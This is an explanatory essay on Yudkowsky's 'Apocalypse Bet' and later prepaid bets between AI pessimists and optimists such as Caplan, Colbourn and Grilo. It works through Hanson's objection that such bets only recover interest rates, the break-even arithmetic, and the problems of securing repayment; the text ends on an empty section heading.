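# Yudkowsky's "The Apocalypse Bet": How to Wager on the End of the World

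## The 2007 contract and Hanson's objection

"The Apocalypse Bet" is a short blog post from August 2007 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, proposed a way to bet on the end of the world. Two people who disagree about an election can each put up $100 and let the winner take the pot. If they disagree about whether humanity will be extinct by 2030, the one who expects extinction has no reason to make the same bet, because if they win, nobody will be left to pay them and there will be nothing to buy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction". He had suggested using market betting odds to explain what he meant by the probability of a disaster, but extinction was a problem for this approach, so he offered the odds as an illustration rather than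 a definition.

The odds he had in mind come from a prediction market. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes these as exchanges for "event contracts", which pay out depending on whether a stated event happens. In *Idea Futures*, an early proposal for such markets, the economist Robin Hanson gave the example of a coupon worth $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020. If it trades at 23 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 23%. In Hanson's design, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $1, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't. The bank holds the dollar and pays it, with interest, to whoever is right. Neither side loses interest by waiting, so the price can be read as a probability.

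The arrangement fails when the event is extinction. The coupon that pays if humanity is extinct is worthless to everybody, however likely extinction is. The other coupon therefore trades at about a dollar, since it pays in exactly the cases where a dollar left in the bank would pay. Prices would imply a near-zero chance of extinction even if every trader expected it. Hanson acknowledged in a later post, *Refuge Markets*, that speculative markets have "an obvious problem" here. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that it is hard to sell a bet that pays "only if the prediction market ceases to exist".

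### The contract

His way round this was to pay the believer in an early end first. Take a pessimist who expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and an optimist who expects that to happen only in 2030. (The names are relative: the optimist is simply the one who gives the end of the world by the earlier date the lower probability.) The optimist pays the pessimist one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has its value then, the flow reverses, and the pessimist pays two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. With ten payments in each direction, the totals are these:

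| Gold becomes worthless | Optimist pays | Pessimist pays back | Net for pessimist | Net for optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 2020 | 10 oz | 0 oz | +10 oz | −10 oz |
| in 2030 | 10 oz | 20 oz | −10 oz | +10 oz |
| not at all | 10 oz | 20 oz | −10 oz | +10 oz |

A pessimist who is right comes out ahead because the ten ounces arrived while gold could still buy something. The rows for 2030 and for no catastrophe are identical, so the contract cannot distinguish someone who expects the end in 2030 from someone who expects no end. The 2030 date only fixes when the repayments stop. The two parties are betting on how long gold keeps its value in the decade after 2020. If it became worthless at the start of 2025, five payments of two ounces would already have returned the optimist's ten, and the optimist would have lost only the use of that gold in the meantime.

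Yudkowsky wanted to turn this into a market. Believers in a late apocalypse would pay believers in an early one until the early date had passed, after which the early believers would pay them back with interest. The trading would settle on a predicted date. Yudkowsky was prompted by yet another online poll about when the "singularity" would come, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond forecasting. He considered such polls worthless and thought a market might be slightly less so. If the market's date hovered around 2080, he wrote, he would pick up as much of "that free money" as he dared by taking the pessimist's side.

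Yudkowsky defined the event in this market as the disruption of trades, or the stakes becoming worthless, no later than some time T, rather than as extinction, because nothing else affects the payments. An engineered plague, a war fought with nanotechnology, or an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway growth in the abilities of AI) would all count, even an explosion that goes so well that nobody cares about gold any more. Yudkowsky calls such a benevolent AI "Friendly", and in the comments he told Michael Vassar that he wanted a date for an "apocalypse meta-event" that included Friendly singularities. He saw no way to distinguish one apocalypse from another by the price, and suggested asking the participants why they had bet.

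The definition is still imperfect. Gold could lose its value without any catastrophe, and one reader of the post looked forward to asteroid mining causing this in the 2020s. A Friendly singularity might leave markets running and debts in force. Yudkowsky said he would want a clause cancelling the debt in that case, and Vassar asked why anyone would worry about repaying a loan after such an event.

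### A loan by another name

Hanson objected in the comments that all bets of this kind "will just recover interest rates". An interest rate is the rate of exchange between goods on one date and goods on another. In his account, it depends on time preference, which is how much more people value having something now than later, and on their belief about whether anyone will actually have to keep a promise to pay later. A forecast of doom is a belief of this second kind, and Hanson thought it "very hard to disentangle" from time preference.

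In Yudkowsky's example, the optimist pays an ounce of gold in 2010 and gets two back in 2020, pays another in 2011 and gets two back in 2021, and so on through ten pairs. Doubling in ten years means growing by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 1.072, each year, so the contract is a string of ten gold loans at about 7.2% a year. A lender who has never heard of the singularity can evaluate it by asking whether 7.2% beats what gold or money would earn elsewhere. If it does, the lender takes the optimist's side. If the market's rate falls below what banks charge, the same person takes the pessimist's side and borrows. Such people have far more money than people with views on the apocalypse, and their trades would set the price. When the idea resurfaced on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong in 2012, in the thread *[link] Betting on bad futures*, one reader made the converse point that the way to bet on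 an early end is to take out loans, and the way to bet against it is to issue them. Another congratulated the world on having finally set up a mainstream prediction market.

Yudkowsky at first resisted, replying that even if the market recovered interest rates in theory, it might be interesting to fill one with people who were thinking about the singularity and see whether they arrived at a different rate. Hanson answered that thick markets already reveal short-term rates. He would welcome markets that revealed very long-term rates more explicitly, but he thought it would be hard to make their participants think about any particular topic, because they would think about whatever mattered most for the price. That seems right for any large market. If the singularity market paid 7% and ordinary long-term lending paid 3%, traders could borrow at 3% and lend at 7% until the gap shrank to what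 the extra trouble and risk of the singularity contracts justified.

Yudkowsky's other reply is stronger. He said the contract would let people issue formal challenges to "put your money where your mouth is". He wanted the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI soon, to be able to bet against the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had spoken of more than a hundred years, with one man's estate paying the other's if necessary. This also seemed to him more honest than borrowing from a banker without expecting to repay. He said he would be uncomfortable with a loan due in 2080 unless both sides understood why he wanted it. A reader disagreed, arguing that a bank that forecast deflation would not volunteer its forecast to a customer taking out a mortgage. Hanson's objection concerns what an onlooker can infer from a market price. It is much weaker against a wager between two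 named people who have publicly stated their disagreement, because the onlooker doesn't need the price to work out what they are betting on.

Yudkowsky nonetheless gave up the idea. He added a line to the post crediting Hanson with pointing out why it "wouldn't work", and left a comment telling his past self, "Robin is just right here, your idea doesn't work". John_Maxwell links to a comment under the post as the place where Yudkowsky changed his mind, in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*, a wiki page of short post summaries. In the 2012 thread, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson had "kinda killed it" and that, after rereading the exchange, he thought he should simply have said "Oops".

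### One payment each way

A 2012 Econlib post by the economist Garett Jones, who had come up with a simpler version of the contract, prompted that thread. In his version, someone who is fairly sure that US Treasury bonds will be worthless in 12 years takes $1 today from someone who disagrees. If the bonds are worthless then, the borrower keeps the dollar. If not, the borrower repays about $2, or perhaps $4 if there is no collateral. Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", since the seller collects the premium at once and pays out only if things go well. A commenter on the 2007 post had already said that the scheme didn't need multiple settlement dates.

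This form, a prepaid bet, makes the arithmetic easy. Let k be the payback multiple, the later payment divided by the first after adjusting for inflation, and let T be the number of years between the two. Let p be the optimist's probability that the world ends before the agreed date. Leave aside default risk, the chance that the pessimist cannot or will not repay although the world has survived. For each dollar paid now, the optimist receives k with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which is worth (1 − p)k on average. Compare that with a dollar lent for the same T years at the real interest rate r, the yearly return after inflation, which grows to (1 + r)^T. The optimist gains if

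(1 − p)k > (1 + r)^T

and solving for p gives the break-even probability

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

An optimist should take the bet if his p is below p*, and a pessimist who applies the same r should take the other side if his p is above it, so the two can bet whenever p* falls between their estimates. Somebody certain of doom has p = 1 and should accept any k. The reader who wanted a single settlement date had also noticed that a firm believer in the end on April 1, 2020 should be willing to sign notes for any amount payable on April 2 in return for almost nothing.

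At the opposite extreme, an optimist with p = 0 needs only k > (1 + r)^T, so for him the bet is purely about interest rates. The economist Bryan Caplan described his own wager with Yudkowsky at Econlib (2017) as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

Now suppose an onlooker knows the terms and nothing else. One ounce of the 2007 contract has k = 2 and T = 10, if gold keeps pace with inflation. The following pairs all satisfy the break-even condition exactly:

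| Real interest rate r | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 4% | 26% |
| 6% | 10% |
| 7.2% | 0% |

A market price of k = 2 could come from traders who require no return for waiting and put the probability of doom at 50%, or from traders who ignore doom and want a 7.2% annual return. The price alone can't determine both the return traders require and the probability they assign to doom. Default risk adds a third unknown, and Jones's figures show how large it can be. At a real rate of 2%, his offer of $2 after 12 years has a break-even probability of doom of 37%, while his offer of $4 has one of 68%. The offers differ only in their collateral, so the gap reflects default risk rather than different opinions about the apocalypse.

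The r in the formula has to be the return on a loan that is certain to be repaid, so it can't be taken from the bond market to solve for p. No such loan exists when the threat is to the whole world, because the catastrophe that cancels the bet also cancels the bond. An optimist choosing between the bet and a bond should therefore compare (1 − p)k with (1 − p)(1 + r)^T, where r is now the bond rate. The factor 1 − p drops out, so he should take the bet whenever k exceeds (1 + r)^T, whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or at 60%. With enough such people in the market, k settles at (1 + r)^T, and the price reveals the interest rate, as Hanson predicted. Jones assumed this when he wrote that the pessimist need offer only "about the normal rate of return". The break-even formula still applies to an optimist who would otherwise spend the money now. For him, r reflects only time preference,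 the yearly reward he would want for waiting if he had no doubt that the later date would come.

Fear of doom can still raise the bond rate, since lenders who expect no future want more interest for waiting. But a high rate is not clear evidence of that fear. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that an early arrival of advanced AI would push real rates up whether the AI turned out well or badly. Individual saving is also ambiguous evidence. Joshua Fox observed in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that a twenty-year-old who expects the economy to end in 2040 has no reason to save for retirement. However, most people who fail to save just don't plan ahead.

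Hanson's own proposal for forecasting disasters supplies the missing second price. He imagined underground refuges, each near a resort that is just as spartan but offers little protection, and a market in tickets to both for particular future dates. Interest rates, general wealth and local growth affect the two tickets in much the same way, but a disaster makes only the refuge ticket more valuable. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore uses the number of resort tickets a trader must give up for one refuge ticket as its indicator of disaster risk. The interest rate roughly cancels out of this ratio, though Hanson admitted that he did not know how best to correct for changes in the local supply of places. Fox pointed out that the tickets bear only on futures in which a shelter would help, the holder has time to reach it, and somebody at the door still honours the ticket.

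## Bets made with money paid in advance

Despite Hanson's objection, individuals have made prepaid bets on the end of the world, or on something close to it. Six are publicly documented between 2008 and 2026. The pessimist in each is either Yudkowsky or Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI. The first payments range from $10 to €10,000. No bet has yet reached its final settlement, though an instalment on one fell due in July 2026.

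### Ten dollars, and a hundred years

In 2008 a commenter called Unknown predicted, under one of Yudkowsky's posts, that somebody would design a superintelligent AI without considering Friendliness and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, he would take $10 now and pay Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. Unknown mailed him the $10, along with something that would later prove who had sent it.

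Another reader asked what would count as such an AI and how long the world would have to survive it, and only Unknown replied. Unknown said the AI would have to be clearly more intelligent than any human, and the world would have to last a week after its arrival. Unknown understood Yudkowsky to think that such an AI would need a week to take over. The bet has no closing date. LessWrong's list of its members' bets puts this one under "decided eventually" and records no resolution.

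Yudkowsky owes nothing until someone builds a superintelligence, so he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever does. Suppose the bet is settled after 30 years and the real interest rate is 2%. Unknown's $10 would have grown to about $18 if invested elsewhere, so Unknown's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who sees more than a 1.8% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, its designers are careless, and the world survives.

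The condition may also be hard to judge. One reader asked how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. In 2017, a commenter named "entirelyuseless" claimed, under the post in which Caplan announced his own bet, to be the person who had paid the $10. The commenter described the condition as the creation of "nonaligned" superintelligent AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. This differs from the original condition, because a company that worked hard on alignment and failed would meet only the 2017 wording.

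The 2012 bet began when Yudkowsky remarked on LessWrong that the Earth would not last a hundred years. A user called MixedNuts offered to pay him $100 immediately in return for $200 in 2112 if Yudkowsky lost, with both sums adjusted for inflation, and sent the money by PayPal. MixedNuts is the optimist and Yudkowsky the pessimist, but Yudkowsky can win without a catastrophe. By "Earth" he had meant the world as we know it, which a Friendly AI would also bring to an end. MixedNuts wins only if most people in 2112 are still biological rather than uploaded to computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all still exist. MixedNuts would be happy to lose to some of the alternatives. The bet resembles the "apocalypse meta-event" of the 2007 post, which counted good and bad singularities alike.

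Yudkowsky called the offer a "no-brainer", since doubling over a century is a return of only 0.7% a year. He offered to let MixedNuts withdraw, and said he felt vaguely guilty when the money arrived. The other terms also favoured him. He could keep the money if he died, and he would owe repayment only when both parties were available, "thawed" if necessary, a reference to freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. MixedNuts can therefore collect only if people still die of old age and Yudkowsky, who would be over 130, is alive or has been revived. MixedNuts did not find this absurd, and thought that rich countries might conquer ageing while poor ones went without the treatment. LessWrong's list records no resolution for this bet either.

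### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known of these bets dates from January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky drafted the terms, which are much more detailed than a bet this small seems to need.

Under one clause, the world has not ended and Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would therefore owe him money after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, and one reader observed that even a nuclear war started by an AI would not count as the end of the world. Under another clause, if people seem to be going about their lives on Earth and nobody definitely knows of anything resembling AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), neither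 side may argue that the world has secretly ended and that everyone is living in a simulation or under an AI's deception.

Yudkowsky wins if no biological humans remain on Earth and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is the matter and energy across the universe that people or their descendants could one day use, and he explained that its loss is what he actually cares about. If the outcome is ambiguous, a third party acceptable to both men decides, giving priority to what has happened to the endowment. This could matter if, for instance, the only survivors were uploaded minds.

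The outcome of the bet also depends on what causes the disaster. Caplan wins if a particular person who wanted to end the world in a particular way used an AGI under their control to do it. He doesn't win if somebody built an AGI and released it because they thought it was a great idea, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him. Caplan would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any case. The clauses about causes therefore determine who was right but not who gets paid, except in odd cases where somebody survives to settle the bet.

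The remaining clauses cover more ordinary problems. If the US consumer price index is abolished or becomes unreliable, the parties will agree on another index or ask a third party to choose one, so that Caplan receives about twice what he paid, in real terms. If Caplan dies, the money goes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

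Caplan's remark that he was mainly betting on interest rates follows from these numbers. Money doubles in just under 13 years at 5.5% a year, so he would be worse off only if he could have earned more than that elsewhere. He thought real rates that high very unlikely, though still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. He had some confidence in his judgement because he had won every bet he had made in public.

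That record was also Yudkowsky's stated reason for betting. In the comments, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, having bet against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet him that AI would destroy the world, hoping to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability" and his own tendency to lose. The terms required Caplan to mention this in his announcement. Yudkowsky stressed that the idea behind the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". But he allowed that readers might draw conclusions from the fact that, when he jokingly considered what to request from Caplan's luck, the world surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

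### Colbourn's bets

Colbourn looked for opponents much more actively. By April 2024, he had spent almost a year offering on the social network X to take money and return twice as much after five years, up to $250,000. One person had accepted, for about $30. Colbourn had also tried and failed to interest Caplan.

His first large bet was with Vasco Grilo, a donor active on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo (2024) explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that 78% of his donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, but he had come to believe that money does more good when spent on animal welfare. He wanted to bet with someone very worried about AI because this would give him more to donate. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year over the next decade. Colbourn had written that AGI was at most five years away and that,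 once it arrived, the chance of doom was about 90%. Grilo proposed a bet modelled on the one between Caplan and Yudkowsky.

In June 2024 Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, raised in line with US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo will choose whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He preferred a direct payment to The Humane League, an animal charity. Paying the charity directly avoids losing a tenth of the money to tax.

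Grilo published his reasoning in full. He keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, which returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, money grows by a factor of 1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet. Full repayment would double his money, so to match the fund he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised sum (1.20 divided by 2). He expected 90%. He estimated the gain at about $8,700 in extra donations, enough to improve about 71,500 chicken-years of life. This is the difference between the €18,000 he expected to receive and the €10,000 he paid, and it leaves out the roughly €2,000 that the money would have earned in his fund.

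Colbourn gave two main reasons for accepting. He thought €10,000 would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than almost twice as much at the end of 2027, since it might help prevent the catastrophe. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and to make people who dismissed the danger back their view with money. For that purpose, he had hoped to bet against an effective accelerationist ("e/acc"), a member of a loose movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, rather than Grilo. He would also have preferred a five-year term, but said he had accepted the shorter one to get the first bet of this kind made.

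Several readers volunteered to bet against Colbourn on similar terms, offering amounts from $100 to six figures. When another reader asked who would take his side, nobody in the discussion came forward. Optimists willing to pay in advance seem much easier to find than pessimists willing to take the money, at least on these terms.

Another optimist reached an agreement with Colbourn in March 2025. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (2025), a post by a forum user called bruce, gives the terms. In return for bruce giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, to bruce or a charity of bruce's choice. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. A disaster that killed seven in eight people would therefore release Colbourn, whereas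 Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan his $200. One reader offered half the sum on the same terms and was willing to raise the threshold to five billion, reasoning that a disaster that reduced the population to five billion would probably reduce it to one billion.

The first instalment is the only scheduled repayment in the six bets that has come due so far. The population condition was clearly met, so Colbourn owed the money. Neither party appears to have said publicly whether he paid. In January 2028 he is due to pay both bruce's second instalment and the €20,000 to Grilo.

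Caplan became one of Colbourn's opponents in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, published in his newsletter *Bet On It* on 21 April, he announced that he had paid "Greg Colburn" $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, the same terms Yudkowsky accepted in 2017. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him until then, so Colbourn's approach two years earlier may never have reached him.

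Caplan considered this a much better deal than his first because his money would double in under four years. He thought believers in AI doom should also consider it a better deal for their side. AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so in their view it was even easier to foresee that he would lose.

People have used prepayment for bets on AI progress that don't mention doom. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting very rapid progress, took $1,000 from another LessWrong user and promised to pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. He later said that his bets of this type had not been rational for him and that he had made them to prove he was serious. In early 2025, Grilo tried to arrange a larger bet with him, but Kokotajlo thought an ordinary loan would suit him better, and Grilo eventually agreed.

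### What the terms imply

The table compares these terms using the formula for the break-even probability, at a real interest rate of 2% and at Grilo's 5%. It also shows the optimist's yearly real return if the world survives and the pessimist pays in full. The table omits the 2008 bet because it has no date.

| Bet | Years to repayment | Payback multiple | Yearly return if repaid | Break-even probability at 2% | Break-even probability at 5% |
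|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts and Yudkowsky, 2012 | 100 | 2 | 0.7% | none | none |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13.0 | 2 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 2 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 1.3 and 2.8 | 1.5 | 21% | 38% | 33% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 2 | 21% | 46% | 40% |

"None" means that the optimist would do better lending at that rate, even if certain to win the bet. The figures for bruce's bet give the total risk up to January 2028, assuming the same risk every year. The rows do not all describe the same event, since bruce's figures are for a fall in population below one billion and MixedNuts's would be for any end of the world as we know it.

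The break-even probability for the 2017 bet depends heavily on the interest rate, falling from 35% to 6% when the rate rises from 2% to 5%. For the bets that run less than four years, the same change lowers it by only five or six percentage points. Hanson's objection that these contracts only recover interest rates therefore applies much less to a short bet with a high payback multiple. Such a bet is still fully exposed to the risk that the pessimist will not pay. Grilo's break-even probability drops from 40% to 34% if the calculation includes his own estimate that he would receive 90% of what he was owed.

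In all three of his bets, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 21% a year. He promised bruce a smaller multiple than he promised Grilo, and bruce described the implied odds as less favourable than Grilo's, but bruce also gets the money back sooner. If the real interest rate is 2%, borrowing at about 21% is a fair price when the risk of doom is between 15% and 16% a year.

The break-even probability in the table only has to lie between the two bettors' estimates, and may be far from both. Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year comes to less than one in two million over the whole term, about a million times smaller than his break-even probability of 40%. Caplan's two bets have break-even probabilities of 35% and 46% at the same interest rate, although he dismissed the danger both times. The second is higher because that bet would double his money sooner.

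Colbourn's own estimate is close to the break-even probability. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, he estimated a 50% chance that doom would spare him the repayment, which makes the expected repayment equal to the €10,000 that PauseAI received. But he also had financial reasons for accepting that did not depend on doom. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by 2028 if the world survived. A return that high puts the break-even probability below zero, so borrowing on Grilo's terms would make sense even for someone who thought doom impossible.

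## Repayment, and whether the pessimist gains

Suppose a pessimist has $300 in savings, takes $100 from an optimist and promises to pay back $200 if the world survives. If he spends everything before the date, he gets to spend $400 instead of $300, but he can't repay if the world survives. If he sets aside $200 as security, he has only $200 to spend, which is $100 less than if he had never bet, and the money he set aside is no use to him if the world ends.

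Investing the security helps only a little. A pessimist who earns a real return of r must set aside k/(1 + r)^T for each dollar he receives. If the bet doubles the optimist's money in 3.7 years and the return is 5%, the pessimist must set aside $167 for every $100. A fully secured bet can't benefit both sides, because the pessimist has extra money to spend only if (1 + r)^T is greater than k, and in that case an optimist with access to the same investments would do better to buy them himself.

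Readers of the 2007 post saw the problem immediately. One pointed out that a diehard believer would be "judgment proof" because he would have given his assets to his church or spent them in Las Vegas, and that requiring collateral would deprive him of the money the contract was meant to give him. Another imagined an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years and cares nothing for his heirs. Whatever he thought about the apocalypse, he would happily take the early payments, expecting to die before repayment was due.

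Yudkowsky later raised the problem himself when Colbourn was offering bets on Twitter. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* agreed with him that Colbourn had no obvious financial gain if he locked up the money he would have to repay. Another thought Colbourn would do better to give his own money to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much so that somebody else would donate the same amount. Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he saw about a 50% chance of surviving beyond five years. But he could also draw on those savings now. Taking out $100 would leave him $120 poorer after 3.7 years at a 5% return, while repaying the bet would cost him $200. The bet is cheaper only if his investments more than double, as he expected.

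In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen restated the dilemma and concluded that neither side has a coherent incentive to bet. That seems too strong, because a pessimist with a salary and few savings can spend $100 now and repay it from later earnings. A commenter suggested making the payment due a year after the bet is decided, so that a pessimist who had spent everything would have time to earn it back. The optimist might then not be paid if the pessimist went bankrupt, or if AI had made it hard for people to earn a living.

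### Securing the debt

Colbourn preferred to offer his reputation as security. He said he valued it more than the sums at stake, though he didn't expect people to take his word for it. One forum user asked why reputation would matter to someone who expected the world to end within four years. A selfish pessimist would risk only a couple of years of disgrace, while an altruistic one would have reason to spend everything on preventing doom and deal with his creditors in the unlikely event that the world survived. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", and that people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created much of the danger.

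Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because he expected the risk from AI to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more worried than before. But this is an optimist's forecast, and if AI looks far more dangerous by the end of 2027, Colbourn will have a stronger reason to spend the money on his campaign. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 bet had similarly argued that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to his devotion to the idea of AI doom. Another thought it mattered most whether anyone would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

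Grilo's and Caplan's agreements make heirs liable if the pessimist dies, but this doesn't help if the estate is empty. A house looks more promising as security because the owner can keep using it. Colbourn had one that he let to visitors, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract would not be enforceable. Another forum user suggested an ordinary loan secured by a mortgage. The loan would not need to mention doom, since nobody will perform contracts after human extinction. But it would have to comply with the rules on mortgage lending, the interest might count as usurious, and in many places a lender with this kind of claim would struggle to force the sale of somebody's home.

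Even a mortgage that guaranteed repayment would help the pessimist less than it seems to. In 2012 a commenter at Econlib noted that a pessimist who can raise no more than his net worth could instead sell everything and spend the proceeds. The mortgage helps him only with wealth that is hard to turn into cash, such as the last 20% of the equity in a home.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until the date, so the pessimist still can't spend it, and both sides must trust the third party. Colbourn also considered smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically. Such a program can't collect more than the deposit, so the deposit must be large enough to cover the debt even after a crash. If the currency might lose half its value, a $200 debt requires a $400 deposit, four times the $100 the pessimist received.

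Donations work differently, by making a default less painful. Grilo was used to giving away several thousand euros a year, and said that paying PauseAI felt much like a big donation and was easier to justify to his family. If Colbourn never repays him, he will have given €10,000 to a cause close to one he used to support. But an optimist who could live with that outcome might have donated anyway. The people with the most to lose from a default are those who would not otherwise give to PauseAI, and according to bruce, Colbourn would rather make these agreements with them.

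bruce's own agreement with Colbourn was an attempt to make the promise legally binding. Colbourn's side of it takes the form of a "conditional gift deed". In English law and the systems derived from it, a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, but a promise made by deed is an exception. The wording also avoids calling the arrangement a wager. Doubts about enforceability seemed to be holding people back from such agreements, so bruce published a template by Tyrone-Jay Barugh, with the warning that it was the most accessible option rather than the most enforceable one.

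Even a perfect deed gives the creditor a claim only on what the pessimist still owns. The instalments may protect bruce more than a deed does. If Colbourn paid the first one on time, it returned $3,125 of the $5,000, so only $1,875 of bruce's money was at risk for the last 18 months.

### An ordinary loan instead

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, told Colbourn that he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about 15,000 after four years, rather than 20,000 plus inflation. Stein-Perlman thought the market for this bet was the market for four-year personal loans.

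A LessWrong user made a similar comparison for Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan. A $100 loan at 6% grows to $213 in 13 years, so Yudkowsky seemed equally well off borrowing from a bank or from Caplan. But the $200 he owes Caplan rises with prices. At 2% annual inflation, it would reach about $259, and the bank would be clearly cheaper.

Such a bank is hard to find. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nobody will make an unsecured loan for consumption or donations with most of the money due in 15 years or more, because most people who would borrow on those terms would default. Some student loans come close to those terms. Kokotajlo said that because of his expectations about AI, his family had not paid off its student debt, and he had bought a car on credit, over as long a period as possible, instead of paying cash.

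Colbourn had assets but no stable income, and had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise. At 15%, the amount owed on a five-year loan would double, which is the return he was offering on X before the adjustment for inflation. Stein-Perlman also suggested that somebody could sell their investments, put half the proceeds into a fund with double exposure to the market, and spend the other half. Colbourn objected that a 50% fall in the market would then wipe out the investment. Stein-Perlman's stronger reply was that if Colbourn couldn't find €10,000 himself, Grilo should worry about whether he would have the money four years later.

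Colbourn's belief that money would do more good now than later is a reason to raise money now, but not to choose a bet over a cheaper loan. Publicity does favour a bet, and Sumner himself allowed that one made sense if the point was for two prominent intellectuals to go on record in a way people would notice. Colbourn gave publicity as his major motive, and one reader took the long discussion of his bet with Grilo as evidence that it had worked.

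The same motive makes the bet a poorer signal of what he believes. Another reader thought it slightly bad for people to make bets they expect to lose money on, present them as forecasts, and hope the publicity makes up for the loss. The reader's "even more hilariously unsound" example was the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, and conceded. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. But a campaigner who accepted the same terms and valued the attention at €5,000 would break even, ignoring interest, if he put the chance of doom at 25%, rather than the 50% needed by someone who gets nothing from the attention.

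A small stake is also weak evidence of sincerity. One commenter mocked the 2017 bettors for signalling their sincerity with "trivial sums of money relative to my income". Colbourn agreed that a smaller bet would have had less impact. But a larger bet also means the optimist needs more security, which the pessimist can least afford to give.

### Should pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by challenging believers in AI doom. He said he had never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, and he thought they obviously would be if they took their view seriously.

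Heavy borrowing runs into the same dilemma as the bets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in another discussion that people can't spend a loan without losing the means to repay it, except for a tiny amount borrowed against their future wages. Another participant had dismissed the idea of borrowing in the expectation of doom as fraud. A third disagreed, arguing that a borrower who is willing and able to repay if the world survives has deceived nobody. But an honest pessimist can then borrow only what he could repay if the world survives, which isn't much more than anyone else with his prospects could borrow.

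*You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong essay answering Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen, gives further reasons for caution. Somebody who expects a collapse by 2030 may be ruined if it comes in 2032. Unusual finances can also make people distrust a campaigner who wants to persuade them. In the essay's example, a pessimist tells a sceptic that he has spent his pension on a farewell tour and a bunker full of weapons and tinned goods, and the sceptic backs away.

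The essay also cites research on people who know they will soon die. Apart from medical costs and some moderate changes in giving and investment, they spend much as they did before. This counts against Caplan's inference, because these people believe they are dying and still don't behave as he thinks sincere believers would. But the comparison is imperfect, because a dying person may want to leave money to a family, while someone who expects everybody to die has no such reason to save.

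A commenter on the essay added that even with a 95% chance of doom, people should plan for the other 5%, when they will want their retirement savings. This is a good reason to save something, but hardly to save as much as someone who expects no catastrophe. Some people who worry about AI have changed how they live. The forum user who had called such loans fraud reported spending more and taking a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on reducing the risk from AI. The pay cut was far larger than anything the pessimists in the six bets stand to lose.

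### Bets that need no repayment

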